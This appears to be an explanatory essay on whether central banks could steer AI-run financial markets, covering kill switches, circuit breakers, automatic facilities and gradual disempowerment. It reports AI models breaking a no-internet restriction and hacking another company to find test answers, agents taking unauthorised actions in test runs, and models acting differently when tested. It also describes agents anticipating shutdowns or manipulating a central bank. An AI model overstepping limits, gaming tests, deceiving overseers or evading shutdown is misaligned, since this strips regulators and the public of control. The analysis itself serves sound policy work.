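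Breeden said the work could also help test remedies, such as building public policy aims into the agents' goals, or a switch that would stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The project had not published results by early December 2026. BIS's description covers how managers divide up their portfolios but does not mention a simulated central bank that changes interest rates or buys bonds while the AI managers try to predict what it will do.

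## Whether a human central bank could steer an AI-run financial system

The debate over whether people could steer an AI-run market still rests on theory and historical comparisons. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about institutions in general, gives the broadest reason for doubt.

### Institutions that depend on people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep governments and markets roughly aligned with their interests by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also do this without trying, because institutions need their work, taxes and obedience. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate workers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

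About 60 per cent of American output is paid to workers. If AI did most of the work, that share would shrink, and so would the incentive to serve the people who used to earn it. Each firm that gave a decision to AI because it was faster or cheaper would add to the change, even if no AI system rebelled.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress has been fast, but the scenarios also depend on firms giving AI real authority, and financial firms have so far given it little.

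A central bank's power over interest rates comes from banks' need for settlement balances rather than from anyone's labour, and a bank run entirely by AI would still need those balances. But a central bank serves people only because a government that answers to them sets its goals. If governments become less answerable to their citizens, central banks will effectively pursue the wrong goals.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect that oversight boards could stay in place and still fail to control the AI systems that carry out policy. For example, a committee might still vote on the interest rate while AI systems prepare its forecasts and draft its options. The researchers also warn that using one institution to control another can shift the burden to the controlling institution. If people rely on the central bank to control an AI-run economy, they depend more on a bank that is under the same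 pressure to hand its decisions to AI.

### Asymmetric understanding

In a paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, Brunnermeier describes how a central bank could keep its powers and still be outmaneuvered by AI agents. Under what he calls asymmetric understanding, the agents can predict how people will respond, while people misread the agents and lack the concepts to follow an explanation. Economists usually study asymmetric information, in which one side knows a fact that the other does not. A used-car seller may know that the engine is faulty, for example, but the buyer would understand this at once if told.

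His example is a game of Go in March 2016 between the program AlphaGo and the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators at first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake, but it helped the program win. The asymmetry disappeared once they understood the purpose of the move. Unpredictability alone does not create such an asymmetry, because an erratic program can be hard to predict without understanding anything, and when two AI traders cannot predict each other, neither has the better understanding.

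AI agents would first learn how the central bank behaves. Its speeches, minutes and past decisions are public, and researchers have already used language models to simulate the Fed's rate-setting committee. The agents could also learn which trades attract a supervisor's attention and which risks the authorities' models leave out. The central bank would have no comparable record of the agents, whose behaviour can change with every update or new instruction.

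The bank would also learn less from prices. Suppose the yield on ten-year bonds rises by 0.3 percentage points. If the bank knows that traders add any increase in expected inflation to the yield they demand, it can infer that they expect 0.3 points more inflation. But if it does not know how AI traders turn information into trades, it cannot tell whether they expect much more inflation, expect no more, or are reacting to its last speech. Central banks already struggle to separate what traders know from what traders think the bank knows. Doing so requires a model of how traders interpret the bank, and the bank would not have one for AI traders.

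Finally, agents could create a situation that obliges the central bank to help. Suppose twenty funds each borrow to hold £3 billion of the same bonds. No single fund is big enough to worry a supervisor, but together they hold £60 billion in a market that normally trades £12 billion a day. If they all had to sell, the bonds might lose 10 per cent of their value without the bank's help and 2 per cent with it. The bank's help would therefore save the funds £4.8 billion. Agents that learned this would have a reason to build the position, even if they never agreed to do so. Brunnermeier thinks the bank might recognise such a trap only afterwards, just as the commentators understood AlphaGo's move only later.

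British pension funds unintentionally put the Bank of England in a similar position in 2022, so a trap like this does not require superhuman insight. AI agents might build one on purpose and time it better. But Brunnermeier offers no experiment in which AI traders trapped a central bank, and Saphir, a journalist who covered the conference, noted that Brunnermeier's paper was mostly free of equations. Brunnermeier presents the trap as an adverse scenario that central banks should prepare for. He thinks AI's benefits to finance, such as cheap personal advice and better fraud detection, will probably outweigh the risks.

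In his conference response to the paper, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the economist Raghuram Rajan asks whether the contest is between humans and AI, or between humans with AI on both sides. He also points out that human traders can be hard to explain and have goals of their own. Regulators handle this with collateral, capital requirements and limits on borrowing, none of which requires them to understand a trader's reasoning. If the twenty funds had to pay for half of their bonds with their own money, they could survive a much larger fall in prices, whether a human or an AI had chosen the bonds. Such rules are a good answer to the danger of traps, but they do not help the bank work out what prices mean.

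Rajan also doubts that AI agents will all act alike. He asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three different poems. That is weak evidence, since chatbots that word their answers differently could still all recommend selling. A more relevant study by Anand and colleagues, which both economists cite, found that language models coordinate less than simpler programs that learn by trial and error.

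### Why halts and switches may fail

Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped in past crashes, but an AI agent could exploit them. Suppose trading stops for 15 minutes when the market is down 7 per cent. At 11:50 it is down 6.8 per cent, and an agent detects that a rival must sell £200 million of shares by noon to repay a loan. The agent sells just enough to trigger the halt. The rival misses its deadline, its lender seizes the shares, and the agent buys them cheaply when trading resumes. A human trader could try this too, but would have to spot the chance within minutes.

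A switch that turned off all AI trading would be more drastic. It might stop a fund that had bought £100 million of bonds before it could sell futures to protect itself. If bond prices then fell by 3 per cent, the fund would lose £3 million on a risk it never meant to take. Many other firms would be in the same position, and the programs that normally offer to buy from them would also be off. Brunnermeier therefore calls the switch partly an illusion. Once markets depend on AI, human traders could not replace it, just as cash could not replace electronic payments.

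Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, adds that AI systems may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. If agents expect the switch to be triggered when prices have fallen by 10 per cent, they have a reason to sell when prices have fallen by 8 per cent. Some members of an expert group convened by the Bank of England also worried that a switch could block payments across the financial system, according to the February edition of the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

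The switch may also be in another country. Financial Institutions News' *BoE suggests AI "kill switch" needed* (2026) reports that an American government action cut Britain off from the most advanced versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Brunnermeier wants central banks to run stress tests in which a widely used model fails or its supplier suddenly withdraws it. Banks would have to show that they could keep essential services going by moving to a rival or older model.

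*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to turn a system off, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems and practised procedures make the interruption less disruptive. By this reasoning, regulators would learn more by turning off AI trading for an hour on a quiet day than by writing a plan for doing so.

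### What each remedy leaves to people

Many speakers at the ECB's annual forum in summer 2026 feared that officials had few or no tools to stop AI from disrupting finance, according to The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). Many proposals exist, but they differ in how much they let people decide once a crisis has begun.

Brunnermeier proposes keeping a separate, slower market for human traders. If AI trading broke down, regulators could turn it off and move essential business into the human market. Having this fallback would make the threat of a shutdown more credible. But splitting trading between two markets would leave each with fewer buyers and sellers in normal times.

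He would also replace finely tuned regulations with strict, blunt ones. A clever agent can look for a loophole in every exception to a rule, and a flat limit on borrowing gives it far fewer places to look. But a flat limit also restrains funds that pose no danger, and he admits that this is a retreat.

Central banks have often been vague about whether they would rescue a firm, hoping that uncertainty would make it careful. Brunnermeier expects AI agents to work out any hidden pattern in such decisions, so only real randomness within announced limits would keep them uncertain. Suppose the bank says it will start buying bonds once prices have fallen by between 5 and 10 per cent, with the exact point chosen at random. A fund that would go bankrupt after a 6 per cent fall could rely on a fixed trigger of 5 per cent, but with a random trigger there is a four in five chance that help would come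 too late.

His last suggestion, which gives officials the most to do, is that a central bank could bypass the markets by trading long-term bonds itself, directing credit or paying interest on digital money that the public holds. It would give up some of the information it gets from markets and take on a much larger role in the economy. Even if it seldom used these powers, traders would find it harder to pressure the bank if they knew it could act without relying on them.

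Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, want central banks to match the speed of AI-run markets by having their own AI, linked directly to the AI systems of private firms. The central bank's system could query the others about how they would react to a fall in prices and find the point at which they would all sell. They also want lending facilities that start automatically when a market indicator crosses a set level. In the most ambitious version, the central bank's AI would test possible rescues on the firms' systems and carry out the best one, either by itself or with a person watching.

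They think requiring human approval in a crisis could even make one more likely. If private AI systems expect the central bank to respond slowly, the safest choice for each is to pull its money out first. But the links would work only if the private systems' answers were honest. Breeden notes evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real situations, so a system might report that it would hold its bonds and then sell them.

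Breeden has raised the idea of market-wide guardrails, which could limit trading instead of stopping it. She considers it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. Brunnermeier sees a similar problem with requiring approval only for large trades. If officials or managers must approve too many trades, they stop reading them, and if they cannot understand a trade, they approve it blindly.

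Both also discuss shaping the agents' goals. Brunnermeier suggests designing agents to treat their instructions as incomplete evidence of what people want, which would give the agents a reason to accept correction. Supervisors could vet firms' AI much as they have vetted banks' own credit risk models since 2004, but they would still have to detect any firm that had secretly given its agent a simpler goal, such as profit.

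| Remedy | Proposed or raised by | What people decide beforehand | What they can still decide in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate human market | Brunnermeier | Who may trade there | Whether to move essential trading into it |
| Blunt rules | Brunnermeier | The rule | Almost nothing |
| Random intervention | Brunnermeier | The limits of the draw | Nothing, if they keep to the draw |
| Direct action around markets | Brunnermeier | The bank's legal powers | How much to buy or lend, and to whom |
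| Automatic facilities | Danielsson and Uthemann | The trigger, the collateral and the price | Almost nothing until the loans fall due |
| Central bank AI | Danielsson and Uthemann | Its goals and spending limit | Whether to stop it, if there is time |
| Market-wide guardrails | Breeden | When trading slows or stops | When and how it restarts |

The proposals conflict over whether a central bank should be predictable. Danielsson argues that if AI traders know the bank will step in when prices drop by a certain amount, they will not coordinate on strategies that pay off only after a bigger drop. Brunnermeier fears that the traders will borrow more because they know help is coming.

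A central bank can stop a run on a sound firm without giving it a profit by promising to lend against good collateral at a high interest rate, but a promise to buy bonds for more than they are worth rewards whoever holds the most of them. Making the bank's help random discourages funds from gambling on a rescue, but it gives lenders to a sound fund a reason to run, because they can't be sure help will come. Randomness therefore suits bond purchases better than emergency loans.

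### A run that lasts ten minutes

Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, and the June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) also describes contagion that could unfold within minutes. Suppose a group of investment funds has £5 billion in cash and owns company bonds that were worth £100 billion last night. The funds have borrowed £90 billion from lenders who can ask for it back at any time. At 10:00 someone reports online that some of the bonds are fraudulent. The lenders' AI agents read the report and start demanding back £9 billion a minute, so by 10:10 they will have demanded all £90 billion. Officials at the central bank notice at 10:02 but cannot meet until 10:30.

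If the report is false, the funds are sound. If it is true, the bonds are worth only £80 billion, and the funds have £85 billion in total to pay debts of £90 billion. Ideally, the central bank would save the funds in the first case and leave the lenders with the £5 billion loss in the second. But nobody can check the bonds in ten minutes, and the funds run out of cash in the first minute.

Under a **preset facility**, the central bank has agreed in advance to lend 85 per cent of last night's value of the bonds. The funds borrow £85 billion, add their cash and repay everyone. If the report is false, the funds can later repay the central bank, and lenders who knew about the facility had little reason to run. If it is true, the central bank has lent £85 billion against bonds worth £80 billion, so it bears the £5 billion loss instead of the lenders. It could protect itself by lending only 75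 per cent, but then the funds could repay just £80 billion, and every lender would rush to avoid holding the £10 billion left unpaid.

**An AI acting for the bank** could examine the bonds and ask the lenders' agents how large a loan would stop the run. If it judged correctly, it would get the best result in both cases. But Danielsson and Uthemann themselves expect AI to be least reliable in a crisis. The lenders would also be £5 billion better off if their agents convinced it that bad bonds were good. Officials could cap its lending and keep a button to stop it, but the lenders would already have demanded £18 billion by the time anyone noticed the run.

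Suppose a trading halt stops bond sales for 15 minutes at 10:03, after prices have fallen by 5 per cent. By then the lenders have demanded £27 billion, and they can keep demanding more. The funds can no longer sell bonds to pay them, so the funds default sooner. A halt that also froze repayments would give officials until 10:18 to decide what to do, or longer if they extended it, but lenders that were counting on the money might miss payments of their own. In 2022, the Bank of England needed a whole night to design its rescue.

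**A market slowed by design.** Brunnermeier suggests batch auctions, which collect orders and match them all at once, mainly to make collusion harder. If the bonds traded only once an hour, nobody could sell them before 11:00. But lenders could still demand their money, so the loans would need a notice period. With a day's notice, officials would have until the next morning to inspect the bonds and decide whether to lend.

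The notice period is the only one of these responses that lets people judge the actual bonds. It also costs the most in normal times. If lenders wanted an extra 0.2 percentage points of interest for waiting, the funds would pay £180 million more a year and be tempted to borrow in a faster market abroad. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect that the more value people lose under a limit on AI, the harder they will try to get around it, so such limits will mostly be stopgaps without international agreement.

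Combining two of the responses would make both cheaper. Suppose half the loans required a day's notice and the central bank also had a preset facility. Lenders could then withdraw only £45 billion in ten minutes. The funds could pay this with their £5 billion in cash and a £40 billion loan from the central bank. That loan would be safe because the bonds are worth at least £80 billion. Officials would have the rest of the day to find out whether the report was true. If it was, the £5 billion loss would fall on the lenders who had agreed to wait, and they would have charged for that risk.

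### Reasons to expect the bank to keep control

Even an AI-run bank that predicted the central bank perfectly could not create the settlement balances it needs. Accurate predictions often help the central bank by moving long-term rates in the direction it wants. Brunnermeier describes this process as "mostly a common-interest coordination game". Better-informed traders are dangerous mainly when they profit at the central bank's expense, as they can when it defends a fixed price or rescues a market. A central bank could limit their chances to do this by making fewer promises to defend prices or rescue markets.

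The authorities could also use legal powers. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, argues that agents can do little at scale without payments, and that most payments pass through a few companies that already have to block money launderers. It suggests that governments could cap what agents spend, prepare powers to cut off dangerous ones, and make firms register the accounts their agents control. Officials could relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated. An agent might use cryptocurrency, but it would usually have to change that into ordinary money to buy anything important, and regulators can watch the exchanges where that happens.

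The power to cut off an AI agent would work well against a rogue shopping agent. It would be much harder to use against a trading firm that supplied half the buyers in the bond market, because cutting off the firm could cause the crash that officials wanted to prevent. Like any veto, this power also cannot make an agent trade in the public interest.

A central bank with its own AI might spot risks that no trader can. Each of the twenty funds in the earlier example knows only its own £3 billion position, but the authorities could add up all twenty. Laws often forbid regulators to share such data, so Danielsson and Uthemann propose that each authority train a shared model on its own data and pass on only the model's internal numbers. If that worked, it could expose the £60 billion position before it became a trap, even if the bank's AI were no cleverer than the funds' AI.

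### Reasons to expect it to lose control

The authorities may not be able to afford AI as good as the traders'. Danielsson and Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), estimate that a high-performing private system costs hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and advise authorities to work with suppliers in their own country. Brunnermeier would forbid companies to release an AI model until supervisors had a more capable one. He thinks that even then, private traders would understand the market better than the central bank.

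The bank would also have to trust its own AI. If officials need an AI system to interpret traders they cannot understand, they may not understand that system either. They could have several systems check one another, but Brunnermeier points out that a hundred nearly identical checkers are little better than one. He also describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, OpenAI models that were supposed to have no direct internet access during a hacking test got around that restriction and broke into part of another company's systems to look for the test's answers. In the other, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

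Those tests involved hacking, and the developers had turned off some of the usual safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how often a central bank's AI would misbehave. But if the AI could lend billions within seconds, even rare misbehavior could do serious damage. Officials could make it safer by limiting it to small loans, but it would then be less able to stop a large run.

Each step towards relying on the central bank's AI could still look sensible. Suppose the AI handles a hundred minor disturbances well while officials watch. They would have good reason to let it handle the next hundred alone, and some of the staff who used to do the work would leave. The bank would then face its first serious crisis with a system that had been proven only on easy cases and fewer people able to take over.

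### How far 1992 is a guide

The human traders who sold sterling in 1992 could go to prison if they broke the law. The Systemic Risk Centre article argues that penalties and lost bonuses do not deter an algorithm. They still matter to the firm that owns it, so the law can deter misconduct as long as the firm can control the algorithm.

Those traders also had limited capital, and so would AI agents. A company can copy an agent a thousand times, but the copies have to share the same money. If a fund has £1 billion and its lenders require it to pay for a tenth of its bonds itself, it can hold no more than £10 billion of them, however clever its agent is. Regulators can lower that limit by making funds pay for a larger fraction themselves.

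In 1992 the Bank of England needed German marks to defend the pound, and it could not create them. A central bank would face the same limit if AI traders attacked its currency peg. In a market for bonds in its own currency, it could create all the money it needed, so the Bank of England's 2022 rescue of the UK government bond market is a closer precedent.

Officials in 1992 could also have understood what the traders understood. Treasury staff had warned ministers, who understood the advice but rejected it. In Brunnermeier's scenario, nobody could give officials such advice in terms they would understand.

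Britain also had a fallback when it lost, because the Bank still controlled sterling interest rates. When the power failed in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments stopped and people could pay only in cash, which worked because both countries still had notes, coins and shops that took them. A country that had let AI run its markets for twenty years might have no such fallback. Brunnermeier compares this to the way satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their way without it. He wants to keep a market for human traders partly so that some people will still know how to trade.
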